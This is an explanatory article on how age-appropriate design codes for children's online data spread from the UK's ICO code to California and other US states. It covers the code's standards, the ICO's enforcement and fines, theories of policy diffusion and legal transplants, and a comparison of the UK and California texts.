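# How age-appropriate design codes spread between jurisdictions and what that predicts for AI rules

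## What a design code is and how laws travel

An age-appropriate design code is a set of rules on how companies must handle children's data and design online services that children are likely to use. The first came into force in the United Kingdom in September 2020. California passed its own two years later, and by 2026 several other American states had followed, often with heavy changes to the text.

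Suppose a photo-sharing app built for adults has become popular in secondary schools, and a 14-year-old girl signs up in an American state that has no privacy law for teenagers. The company may make her profile public, leave location sharing on, record which pictures she lingers over to choose what to show her next, and display a large "yes" button when it asks for her contacts. The terms of service, which she won't read, cover all of this.

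If the same child lived in London, her account would be covered by a code written by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Under the ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), her account starts on high-privacy settings, with location tracking and profiling off, unless the company shows a compelling reason for a different default that takes account of the child's best interests. If she lets friends see where she is, that option turns off again when the session ends. The company may collect only the data it needs for the parts of the app she is using. She can change her settings herself, but the company may not nudge her into loosening them. The code covers any service "likely to be accessed by children", even one designed for adults.

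### Consent, age limits and design

The older American approach relies on parental consent. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law of 1998, requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13, if the service targets children or the company actually knows the child's age. It does not cover a 14-year-old. For a younger child, much depends on the parent's one decision, and COPPA mostly does not regulate the app's feeds, notifications and sharing defaults. The ICO doubts that such decisions mean much, because parents and children struggle to make informed choices about data, and often their only real choice is to stay off the service. The code therefore puts the responsibility on the provider. It adds to parental consent, since UK law also has a consent rule for under-13s.

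Other laws restrict children's access to online services. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes Florida's version, which stops anyone under 14 from holding a social media account and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. The UK code instead aims, as the ICO describes it, to protect children within the digital world.

All these approaches face the problem of age assurance, which means any method of finding out how old a user is, from a self-declared birthday to an identity check. A ban works only as well as its age check, which adults must also pass. A company under the UK code can avoid checking ages by giving every user the child's protections. The UK's culture department, DCMS, told Parliament in its *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) that even a company that sorts users by age may rely on self-declaration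 if the risk is low enough.

The table lists the UK code and the American laws that Loeb & Loeb class as design codes.

| Enacted | Place | Instrument | Legal status, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | United Kingdom | Statutory code of practice under the Data Protection Act 2018 | In force since 2 September 2020; companies had to conform from 2 September 2021 |
| 2022 | California | Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Preliminary injunction blocks part of it |
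| 2023 | Connecticut | Duties to minors in state privacy law | In force since 1 October 2024; amendments due 1 July 2026 |
| 2024 | Maryland | Age-Appropriate Design Code | In force since 1 October 2024; lawsuit pending, no injunction |
| 2024 | Colorado | Duties to minors in state privacy law | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| 2025 | Montana | Duties to minors in state privacy law | In force since 1 October 2025 |
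| 2025 | Nebraska | Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | In force since 1 January 2026; wider scope due 17 July 2026 |
| 2025 | Vermont | Age-Appropriate Design Code | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| 2026 | South Carolina | Age-appropriate design code | In force since 5 February 2026; lawsuit pending, no injunction |

### Four routes and a market effect

Policy diffusion is political scientists' term for the spread of a policy from one government to another. Adoption dates alone don't explain why a policy spread. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied the spread of antismoking laws among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of four separate mechanisms.

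Laws can spread through learning, when officials watch what a policy does elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to succeed. Success is hard to measure city by city, so in their study of smoking laws Shipan and Volden instead measured how widely other cities in the same state had already adopted the rule. They could defend this because cities seldom repealed smoking laws and health researchers had found that the laws worked. Design codes have a much thinner record, so a count of adopters is weaker evidence of learning. If learning did drive their spread, we would expect later legislatures to wait for results, keep the provisions that worked and drop the ones that failed. But Shipan and Volden's definition of learning covers the politics of a policy as well as its effects. By that definition, a legislature that rewrites a code because a court blocked an earlier one is also learning, though about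 how to survive a lawsuit rather than whether the code helps teenagers.

Economic competition works through spillovers. A town considering a restaurant smoking ban may hold back for fear of losing diners to the next town. Spillovers can also encourage adoption, as when several governments gain from having the same standard. The fear of losing business seems to affect design codes less than smoking bans, since a company can't escape Vermont's code by moving its office when the duty depends on where its users are. A company could still withdraw its service from a small state. If competition shapes adoption, we would expect small states to wait for large ones, and some to adopt matching text to spare companies from differing rules.

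Imitation is copying another government in order to resemble it. Shipan and Volden compare it to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did, without thinking about the landing. They tested for it by checking whether cities followed their nearest larger neighbour, and found that its effect faded sooner than those of the other mechanisms and that larger cities relied on it less. If design codes spread by imitation, a burst of near-identical bills would appear soon after a prestigious government acted, and then the number would fall. The bills would include copied phrases that serve no purpose in their new setting.

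The fourth route is coercion, which in a federal system mostly means higher levels of government constraining lower ones. A state can forbid its cities to pass stricter rules, and the tobacco industry sought such state laws to hold back local ones. Cities were less likely to act once the state had acted, and less likely still if the state law barred stricter local rules. For design codes, Congress holds the power to coerce, but Loeb & Loeb note that it keeps trying and failing to pass children's privacy legislation. If coercion were affecting the spread of design codes, state activity should drop when a federal law passes, or perhaps when one seems close to passing.

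*Transnational diffusion*, a survey of research on countries, sorts the routes in the same way but uses "emulation" in place of "imitation". The routes overlap in practice, as Shipan and Volden admit. For example, lawmakers can learn from a neighbour's restaurant smoking ban, and the same ban can also shift customers. Telling the routes apart for design codes therefore requires looking at the wording of the bills and what sponsors knew when they drafted them, as well as the order of adoption.

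A rule can also spread without a second government acting. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, describes how companies that must obey strict European Union rules often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. This is the de facto Brussels effect. In the de jure form, other governments enact the rule themselves. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because firms that have already paid to comply benefit from lobbying for the same rule at home, where it would burden rivals that have not. Governments may also copy the EU's text because it is a convenient template. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) assesses the two forms separately for the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal.

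Bradford (2021), in the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the Brussels effect. The government needs a large consumer market, the institutions to regulate it, and the political will to set strict rules. The rules must target something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it impractical or unattractive to run different versions for different places, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. The theory could apply to any jurisdiction, but Bradford holds that only the EU meets all five conditions. The UK's market is much smaller than the EU's.

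Most of the doubt about design codes concerns non-divisibility. A carmaker facing two emissions standards may need two engines, but an app can presumably set different defaults for British and American teenagers. Bradford still counts privacy among the areas where firms tend to build to a single standard, and adds that a company may not want to tell some customers that it takes less care of them than of others. If that is right, companies should have changed their products worldwide after the UK code, before laws elsewhere required it. They should also have lobbied for copies of the code, but NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, challenged California's version in court, which is early evidence against the theory.

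### Whether a rule survives the journey

Lawyers have a parallel dispute over legal transplants, rules that one legal system takes from another. In *Legal Transplants* (1974), Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, attacked the idea that a society's law is closely tied to the society it governs. Much of Europe's private law is borrowed Roman law that kept working in societies very different from Rome. Watson explained this borrowing by the way lawyers work. They have to argue from authority, so they would rather take a rule from a respected system than invent one.

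Pierre Legrand thinks the word "transplant" is misleading. In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*, he argues that a rule consists of words plus the meaning a legal culture gives them, and that only the words can migrate. The two men disagree less than the titles of their works suggest. Watson accepted that a borrowed rule is not the same in its new home, and claimed only that rules, concepts and structures travel, without the spirit of the system they came from.

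In *Legal Irritants* (1998), Teubner objects to both Legrand and Watson. He argues that Legrand cannot easily explain the many quick and smooth transfers between Western countries, and offers little evidence for so sweeping a claim. Watson, he says, overlooks the outside pressures that lead lawyers to look for foreign rules. Teubner's own example is the duty of good faith, which a European directive on consumer contracts imposed on British law after British judges had rejected it as unworkable. He argues that a foreign rule like this acts as an irritant, because lawyers and courts have to rebuild its meaning from scratch and the surrounding law changes as they do. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether British law would absorb or expel the duty, and a project meant to unify law can create new differences.

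If Watson is right, lawyers and professional drafters should carry the UK's terms into American statutes with little alteration, and the terms should work there despite a very different constitution. If Legrand is right, the same words should appear but mean something else. "Best interests of the child" is the obvious candidate. In Britain the phrase draws on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, points out in *Cracking the Code(s)* that the UK has ratified the convention and the United States has not. Teubner's view predicts the most change. The code should become a different kind of law in the American courts, and American doctrine should change as well, because judges would have to decide questions about software design that they had not faced before.

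### The American tests

Most of those questions arise under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. The answers depend largely on whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A rule that the app must keep posts about dieting away from the 14-year-old is content-based, but a rule that her location must be off by default is not.

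Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. Alvarado and Jackson (2024) explain in *The California Age Appropriate Design Code Act May Be the Most Important...* that content-neutral restrictions and rules on commercial speech get a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and no more restriction than that interest needs. Neither test applies to a rule that doesn't affect speech, so lawyers argue most over whether design is speech. Alvarado and Jackson find it extreme to call all digital design expressive, though they accept that an algorithm for ranking posts might express a company's editorial judgment.

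The First Amendment also protects the right to stay silent. Forcing someone to state something is compelled speech, and a duty to write an impact assessment, a report on the risks a service poses to children, can look like that. Defenders of such duties point to nutrition labels and medical warnings, which courts have let stand.

A law can also be void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Such vagueness leaves officials free to enforce the law as they please. California's code is open to this challenge. By Alvarado and Jackson's count, its text uses "harm" or a variant 11 times and never defines a specific harm.

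The remaining terms concern procedure, which often decides what happens in practice. In a facial challenge, a company or trade association asks the court to strike down a law as written, regardless of whether or how the state has applied it to anyone in particular. In a free-speech case, the challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, which requires examining the range of services the law covers. The photo app's owner could instead bring an as-applied challenge, which concerns only that app. This is easier to prove but protects nobody else.

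Such cases take years, so challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement in the meantime. The judge weighs whether the challenger will probably win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and whether fairness and the public interest favor an injunction. The order therefore rests partly on a prediction, and a higher court can narrow, lift or suspend it during an appeal. Severability determines how much of a law survives when a court strikes down one part. If the court strikes down the impact assessment, the location rule may survive, provided it can work alone and the legislature would have wanted it without the rest.

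Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can expressly override state law, and a state rule also gives way if it conflicts with a federal one. COPPA already bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with its treatment of children's data. A broader federal statute could halt the state codes with a single clause, much as state legislatures once stopped cities from passing tougher smoking laws.

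## How the UK code works and what enforces it

The code began as an amendment to a data protection bill. Baroness Kidron, founder of the children's charity 5Rights, led the debate in Parliament, according to the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*. As the 5Rights Foundation's *Age Appropriate Design Code* explains, the amendment became section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which made the ICO responsible for writing the code. The section defines the code's standards as those the ICO thinks desirable "having regard to the best interests of children". Parliament set the code's scope and purpose and left its content to the ICO.

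According to the ICO, Parliament deliberately chose a wide scope because child protection laws abroad had covered only services designed for children, and so missed many that children used. The ICO interprets "likely to be accessed" as more probable than not. A company that thinks its service falls below that threshold should record why, and must reconsider if it later learns that a significant number of children are using it. An adult-only service should focus on keeping children out, and the code does not apply if it succeeds.

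The ICO consulted on a draft with 16 standards from 15 April to 31 May 2019. Impact assessments came near the end of the draft. The final code has 15 standards, with impact assessments second and governance in a separate chapter. Technology companies and news publishers had objected to parts of the draft, and the ICO responded mostly by clarifying it. Its press release, *15 ways you can protect children online*, lists a risk-based approach to age checks, a clearer account of which services the code covers, and answers to questions from the media. Companies also got a 12-month transition, the longest the Act allowed. Under the final code, a publisher with editorial control may have grounds to leave profiling for its news feed on by default, because children have a right to information.

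The code went before Parliament on 11 June 2020 and came into force on 2 September. Brexit then extended it to companies that offered their service to British users and had an office in, say, Dublin but none in the UK. The code had not applied to these companies until the UK left the EU's data protection system.

### The fifteen standards

| No. | Standard | What a service must do |
|---|---|---|
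| 1 | Best interests of the child | Make children's best interests a primary consideration in design |
| 2 | Impact assessments | Assess and reduce the risks to child users before launch |
| 3 | Age-appropriate application | Establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk, or protect everyone |
| 4 | Transparency | Explain each use of data in language a child of that age can follow |
| 5 | Detrimental use of data | Avoid uses of data that evidence or official advice has shown to harm children |
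| 6 | Policies and community standards | Enforce its own published rules, including age limits |
| 7 | Default settings | Start children on high-privacy settings |
| 8 | Data minimisation | Collect only what the feature in use needs |
| 9 | Data sharing | Disclose children's data only for a compelling reason |
| 10 | Geolocation | Keep location off by default and show when tracking is on |
| 11 | Parental controls | Show the child an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring |
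| 12 | Profiling | Keep profiling off by default and protect children from its harmful effects |
| 13 | Nudge techniques | Avoid designs that push children to give up data or privacy |
| 14 | Connected toys and devices | Include tools that let the product meet the code |
| 15 | Online tools | Give children easy ways to use their data rights and report concerns |

The best-interests standard affects how companies apply the others. It comes from Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and the ICO had to consider the UK's obligations under that convention when it drafted the code. The standard makes a child's best interests a primary consideration, which leaves room for others. Two children's interests may conflict, and a company may pursue a profit, though the ICO thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. The convention also protects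 play, friendship and access to information, so the standard covers children's access to a service as well as their safety on it. Best interests matter most in the standards on defaults, data sharing, location and profiling, where they limit the compelling reasons a company may give for an exception. For example, a video service might leave profiling on to remember that a deaf child needs subtitles.

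Under the code, a company compares the risk its data use creates with how sure it is of users' ages. If it isn't sure enough, it can reduce the risk, check ages more carefully or give all users the protections meant for children. It can estimate age from behaviour, use an outside checking service or ask an adult account holder. The ICO advises against making passports the only option, because some children have no identity documents. A company that collects data to check ages may not reuse it to send birthday offers. The code describes five age bands, from under-fives to 16- and 17-year-olds. When a seven-year-old tries to loosen a privacy setting, the app should tell her to leave it alone or get an adult, using a cartoon or recording, for example. A 16-year-old should get an explanation of the risks and a suggestion to check with an adult.

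Each kind of profiling needs its own on/off setting, and advertising based on a child's behaviour should almost always have one. A company that uses a child's data to recommend posts is responsible for what it recommends, even if other users wrote the posts. If it cannot keep harmful material out of those recommendations, it must not profile children to make them. In practice, this rule about data use also affects what children see.

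The nudging standard covers designs such as making a low-privacy option take one click and a high-privacy option six. Companies may nudge children towards more privacy or taking a break. For connected toys, the ICO's example is a talking teddy bear that sends a child's speech to the maker's servers. The maker should add a signal, such as a light, to show when the bear is recording, and collect nothing while the bear listens for its name. Since children share toys, the default settings have to suit any child who uses one.

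### A location feature in an impact assessment

Suppose the photo-sharing app from the earlier example plans to add a map where friends can see one another. The ICO's process has seven steps.

1. The company identifies the need for an assessment. The ICO treats any service likely to be accessed by children as high-risk processing, so the company cannot skip this, and it must finish before the map launches.
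2. It describes the map: how precisely and how often the app records location, how old the users are, what the company earns from the feature, and whether the design presses people to switch it on.
3. It consults children and parents. A large company that doesn't must record why. It might learn here that teenagers share their whereabouts because refusing looks unfriendly.
4. It tests whether the processing is necessary. A navigation app cannot work without location, but a photo app can, so the map needs its own switch. The company also has to consider whether showing a town would do as well as showing a street.
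5. It rates each risk by likelihood and severity. An adult using the map to find a child is unlikely in any one case but very serious, and the ICO counts a small chance of serious harm as a possible high risk. Pressure from friends is more common and usually less severe.
6. It chooses safeguards. The code's own measures are the minimum: the map starts off, a symbol shows when sharing is on, and sharing stops when the session ends. The company could go further and limit the map to friends the child has approved.
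7. It records its conclusions and the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and builds the safeguards into the product. If a high risk remains, it must consult the ICO before launch.

The ICO reviewed 32 platforms and found that 13 let children share their location. It also raised questions with Snap and Meta about the maps on Snapchat and Instagram.

### The law behind the code

Under section 127 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, failing to follow the code does not by itself make anyone liable to legal proceedings. But the ICO must take the code into account when it decides whether a service has obeyed data protection law, and so must the courts wherever it is relevant. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Beyond the OSA/DSA* that this gives the code more weight than the ICO's ordinary guidance.

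The binding rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept its own version of after Brexit. It requires companies to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, to build data protection into the design of their services, and to assess high-risk processing in advance. The code explains what these duties mean for children. The GDPR also requires companies to demonstrate that they comply, which gives the code much of its force. A company that ignores the code has to show in another way that it treated children's data fairly, and the ICO warns that this is likely to be harder. The ICO can issue reprimands, order changes or impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

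Phrases such as "compelling reason" and "detrimental to their wellbeing" are workable in the code because a specialist regulator, the ICO, applies them in proportion to the risk. They would be risky in a law that punished every misreading. A small online shop has to do much less to comply than a social network. The ICO considers a company's size and the technology available to it, and is more likely to give it time to make changes if it has documented good reasons for its approach. It can fine a company only for breaking the underlying law.

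Because of this flexibility, a company cannot always tell from the text whether it has done enough, and much depends on where the ICO chooses to look. For example, around 90% of British children play games on digital devices, but the ICO did not announce its monitoring programme for mobile games until December 2025, more than four years after the transition ended.

### Fines and pressure

The best-known fine, £12.7 million against TikTok on 4 April 2023, did not rest on the code. The ICO's penalty notice covers May 2018 to July 2020, a period that ended five weeks before the code came into force. The ICO (2023) estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 had used the app in 2020, against TikTok's own rules, and found that the company had used children's data without parental consent.

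TikTok argued that the ICO had no power to fine it because it handled data for "special purposes", a legal category covering journalism, art, literature and academic work. The First-tier Tribunal rejected this in June 2025, and the Upper Tribunal dismissed a further appeal in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026). The appeals did not concern the code itself. The barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, in *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026), describe the issue as the regulator's power over platforms that host users' content, so a win for TikTok could have weakened enforcement beyond this case. In September, The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026) reported that the company would pay the fine almost three and a half years after it was issued. TikTok still disagreed with the decision.

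The ICO launched its Children's code strategy in April 2024, a month before it closed an inquiry into Snap's My AI chatbot without a fine. The strategy used the code's standards as a checklist for social media and video platforms. According to the ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025), the regulator reviewed 32 platforms and questioned 12 about their default privacy settings. By December 2025, nine of the 12 had shown good practice or made at least some changes. Two more had restricted their services to adults, and the last was unavailable in the UK. The ICO achieved this without fines, though adults-only terms are an awkward result for a code meant to protect children while they use online services.

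The ICO did fine companies when it found they had failed to check ages. Imgur, an image-sharing site owned by MediaLab, allowed under-13s only with parental supervision, but DLA Piper's *Protecting children online* (2026) explains that it had no age assurance. Imgur blocked British users on 30 September 2025, three weeks after the ICO gave notice that it intended to fine the company. The ICO still fined MediaLab £247,590 on 5 February 2026. Mondaq's *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* dates the failures from September 2021, when the code's transition year ended.

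On 24 February 2026 the ICO announced a £14.47 million fine against Reddit. It found that Reddit barred under-13s in its terms but had no reliable way to keep them out, and so had no lawful basis for using their data. The ICO also found that Reddit had not carried out an impact assessment for children before January 2025, although it had always allowed teenagers to use the site. Reddit appealed in April, and a hearing was set for March 2027. On 4 December 2026 the ICO said that Reddit had withdrawn the appeal, as Wraight (2026) reports in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*.

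The ICO fined MediaLab and Reddit under data protection law. The code is indirectly relevant because its standards on age, impact assessments and upholding published rules cover the same failings, and the ICO had to take it into account from September 2021. None of the three fines was for a nudge, a public default profile or a location setting. Companies have changed those features under pressure from the ICO, so no tribunal has yet tested how far the law behind the relevant standards goes.

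The ICO's investigation into TikTok's recommendations for 13- to 17-year-olds could provide a test. The ICO opened it in February 2025 and demanded documents. TikTok appealed, again using the "special purposes" argument, and did not have to hand anything over while the appeal lasted. The News International's account suggests that TikTok has dropped this appeal too.

The ICO's work now focuses mainly on age checks. The regulator considers self-declared ages inadequate on their own for high-risk services. In March 2026 it wrote to TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, asking them to strengthen their checks. The ICO (2026) reported in May that some of these platforms were taking or considering further steps. By August the ICO was considering action against six high-risk services and had extended the strategy by six months, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have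 reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026).

### Two newer Acts

The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, a role in protecting children. The Act imposes duties of care on platforms, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms. It regulates harmful content directly, while the design code regulates the use of data. Ofcom's child protection codes took effect in July 2025 and require pornography services, and platforms that allow certain harmful content, to use "highly effective" age assurance. This gives many services less freedom than the design code does. The two systems overlap on recommendations, since a feed that sends dieting videos to a 14-year-old could raise questions under both. In July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok does enough to protect children from harmful content (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the UK's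 communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*).

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 brought part of the code's approach into binding law. Section 81 amends the UK GDPR's rule on data protection by design, so that providers of services likely to be accessed by children must take account of "children's higher protection matters". These include how best to protect and support children who use the service, and the fact that their needs change with age. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, notes that the Act does not make the code itself binding. Companies can still depart from a standard if they can justify it, but they now have an explicit statutory duty to consider children when designing their services.

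The ICO has not yet revised the code to reflect the change, though it updated its general guidance on children's data in 2026. Mondaq expects the ICO to revise the code later, and the government would have to lay the revisions before Parliament. The ICO is also working on a statutory code for AI that will cover children's data, and the government plans to require another for educational technology.

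## How the UK code was carried to California and what changed on the way

Baroness Kidron promoted the code in Washington before taking it to California. On 18 May 2021, while British companies still had three months to adapt, she told a US Senate subcommittee that the code was already making companies redesign their services. In September, Senator Edward Markey and two members of the House asked Amazon, Facebook, Google and three other companies to give American children the same protections. Congress passed no law. In a February 2022 briefing that became public two years later, 5Rights Foundation (2024) and its Californian partners wrote that "As California goes, so goes the Nation" and suggested that a state law might end the impasse.

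In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave journalists thousands of internal documents, and Alvarado and Jackson credit the leak with feeding the debate about social media and children. 5Rights Foundation (2022) quoted leaked research on Instagram and teenage girls' body image in a letter to the state Senate. The leak helps explain why legislators wanted a law in 2022, but not why they chose this one. Kidron had been promoting the code in Washington for months before Haugen came forward, and *Designing a safer online world for children is possible* (Wicks and Kidron, 2022), which launched the California bill, doesn't mention the leak.

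Buffy Wicks, a Democrat from Oakland, and Jordan Cunningham, a Republican from San Luis Obispo, introduced AB 2273 in February 2022. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 2273* (2022), the Assembly passed it by 72 votes to none in May, and one senator opposed it in the Judiciary Committee in June. The full Senate passed it unanimously on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 15 September. Common Sense Media complained in its *Statement on the Passage of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022) that the Senate had held up AB 2408, a bill to make platforms liable for addictive features, earlier in August. AB 2273 was probably easier to support because it was a privacy bill whose requirements large companies were already partly following abroad.

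### Who wrote the bill

Days before the Senate vote, Techdirt's *Why Is A British Baroness Drafting California Censorship Laws?* accused Kidron of "literally writing legislation for California". Its evidence was that Senate staff had listed 5Rights as a source of the bill, and that two unnamed people in Sacramento thought this meant the charity had helped to write it. An outside group that sponsors a California bill may have drafted it or only persuaded a legislator to introduce it. Kemp's *A Closer Look at the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022) had already described the bill as "written and driven by" 5Rights.

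More evidence came in June 2024, when the Sacramento lobbying firm Capitol Connection registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a federal law that requires people who lobby for foreign organisations to disclose it. Capitol Connection's *Registration Statement* (2024) lists $50,000 in payments from 5Rights for work that included negotiating the bill's wording with other interested groups. An opinion piece in DC Journal suggested that 5Rights may have broken the law, and Foundation for Freedom Online's *The British Campaign Group Exporting Digital ID to America* cites the filings as evidence of a planned transfer of policy. The registration was late, because agents have ten days to register and the firm had started work more than two years earlier.

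But 5Rights had been open about its role. 5Rights Foundation's *Bipartisan Bill based on UK privacy law announced by Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks* named the charity as the bill's sponsor, and the firm had registered under California's own lobbying law in April 2022. The firm also told the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) that no foreign government controlled or financed 5Rights. The firm began work two months after Wicks introduced the bill, so its filings can't show who wrote the first draft. In July 2022 it logged discussions of amendments that Google, Amazon, Meta, Snap and the video game industry's trade association had requested.

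The sponsors said they were copying a law that worked. Wicks and Kidron pointed to changes companies had made since the UK code, such as Instagram's plan to stop unknown adults messaging under-18s. The games company Roblox supported the bill in a letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2273* (2022). Roblox had already introduced many of the UK protections worldwide and welcomed a law that would formalise them in California. Bradford's theory predicts this behaviour from firms that have already paid to comply. But Roblox was one company, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill.

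There is some evidence that California's sponsors learned from the UK's experience, but it is limited. Wicks introduced the bill less than six months after the UK's transition year ended and more than a year before the ICO fined TikTok. The sponsors could show that large companies were able to change their products, but they had no evidence yet that the changes had made children safer or happier.

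Both accounts can be true. 5Rights brought the idea and probably much of the language, and legislators accepted it partly because it looked tested. Some of the final text is plainly copied. Its findings divide childhood into the same five age bands as the UK code, including "core primary school years", a British phrase for what Americans call elementary school. The bands were missing from the version that the Assembly privacy committee considered in April, so someone added them after Californian staff had begun rewriting the bill. No duty in the act refers to them, which suggests imitation, although the findings also invite businesses to consult the UK guidance, where the bands do have a use.

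### The two texts compared

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a comparison co-written by an architect of the UK code. According to the comparison, the UK code is more than ten times as long as the California act because it explains its policy reasons and gives examples of how to comply. The table compares the code with the California Legislature's *The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022) as Newsom signed it.

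| Provision | UK code | California act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statutory code that the regulator and courts must take into account | Statute with ten duties and eight prohibitions |
| Underlying law | UK GDPR, which requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data | California's consumer privacy law, which has no such rule |
| Companies covered | Online services of any size | For-profit businesses above a revenue or data threshold |
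| Coverage test | More probable than not that children will use the service | Reasonable to expect that they will, based on six indicators |
| Enforcer | ICO, a specialist regulator | Attorney General, through the courts |
| Maximum penalty | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations, $7,500 for intentional ones |
| Proportionality | Applies throughout | Written mainly into the rules on estimating age |
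| Time to fix mistakes | At the ICO's discretion | 90 days, if the business has substantially met its impact assessment duties |
| Impact assessment | Consult children and parents, and the ICO if a high risk remains | Address eight listed questions and give the Attorney General a copy on request |
| Best interests | A primary consideration in design | A legislative finding, and an exception the business must prove |
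| Location | Off by default unless there is a compelling reason | No precise location by default unless strictly necessary |
| Manipulative design | No nudging children towards less privacy | No "dark patterns" that do this or lead children into materially detrimental actions |
| Connected toys | Covered | Delivery or use of a physical product excluded |

California's maximum penalty depends on the number of children affected, not on the company's turnover as in the UK. If the photo-sharing app has 100,000 teenage users in California and negligently breaks a rule in a way that affects all of them, the maximum is $250 million, or $750 million if the violation was intentional.

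The 90-day cure period covers only businesses in "substantial compliance" with the act's first four duties, all of which concern impact assessments. The Attorney General must give these businesses notice and time to fix a violation, such as a bad default setting, before suing. A company that has done no assessment can be sued at once, even if its default settings are good.

In their letter opposing the bill, the chamber and TechNet contrasted this with British practice. They wrote that the ICO gives detailed guidance and lets companies correct mistakes before it fines them, while AB 2273 would turn standards resembling "industry best practices" into binding law. They had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the legislation partly supports them. The bill as introduced required the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's specialist regulator, to write regulations by April 2024.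 The final act allows the Attorney General to write them but does not require it. It also creates a working group of ten unpaid experts, whose first report was due only six months before companies' duties began in July 2024. Companies could consult the ICO's guidance, but the Attorney General did not have to follow it.

The act also treats small companies differently. The UK code covers them but expects less of them. California takes its definition of a business from its consumer privacy law, which covers companies that have annual revenue above $25 million, buy, sell or share personal data on at least 100,000 residents or households, or get at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. A company that meets none of these thresholds has no duties under the act. A mid-sized firm that meets one is subject to the same wording as Meta, with few references to proportionality.

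The coverage test changed more than once. The first version asked whether it was reasonable to expect that children were "more likely than not" to use a service, close to the ICO's reading of the UK test. In April Wicks agreed to drop the "more likely than not" threshold. The final act names six indicators:

1. The service is directed to children, as COPPA defines this.
2. Reliable evidence about its audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
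3. It carries advertisements marketed to children.
4. It is the same as, or substantially similar to, a service that many children routinely use.
5. It has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities who appeal to them.
6. The company's own research shows that children make up a significant part of the audience.

Committee staff noticed that the bill's definition overlapped with the federal COPPA regulations, which refer to animated characters, music, child celebrities, advertising and audience evidence. American businesses already knew these terms. But the COPPA regulations use them to identify services aimed at children under 13, while the California act covers everyone under 18. Many services for adults have music that interests 17-year-olds, and the act doesn't specify whether one indicator is enough for a service to be covered.

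### The impact assessment

Before California adopted its code, the ICO expected companies to consider in their impact assessments whether their use of data could expose children to harmful content. The UK expectation, however, is tied to how companies use data.

As introduced, the California bill defined the assessment as a survey of risks to children and left a taskforce under the privacy agency to recommend the specific items. By August the legislature had written eight questions into the bill. Where applicable, a company had to address whether its design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", lead them to harmful contacts, draw them into harmful conduct or leave them open to exploitation, though the act does not define "harmful". The company also had to consider its algorithms, its targeted advertising, features such as autoplay that prolong use, and its handling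 of sensitive data.

For the photo app's planned map, the two systems would produce similar documents. Both would lead the company to consider whether an adult could use the map to find a child, but only the UK process would call for consulting teenagers and parents. The results would differ more for the app's feed. In California the company would have to write down, in answer to the first question, whether content such as users' posts about dieting might harm children. If it identified a risk from its data practices, it would have to draw up a timed plan to reduce or remove it before children used the feature. The Attorney General could then require the company to hand over the assessment within five business days.

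The act's wording also leaves the scope of the duty unclear. The act defines the assessment as a survey of risks from a company's "data management practices" and limits the mitigation plan in the same way. Yet several of the eight questions concern design or content and don't mention data. A company could reasonably read the act as a privacy rule, or as an instruction to identify speech that the state might consider bad for children. In 2024 a federal appeals court chose the second reading and kept the duty blocked as compelled speech (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2246*, 2026).

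### Best interests of the child

Under the UK code, a company weighs a child's best interests alongside other considerations. The 5Rights briefing for California described the principle more strongly, saying that the child's interests must be "paramount" when they conflict with the service's.

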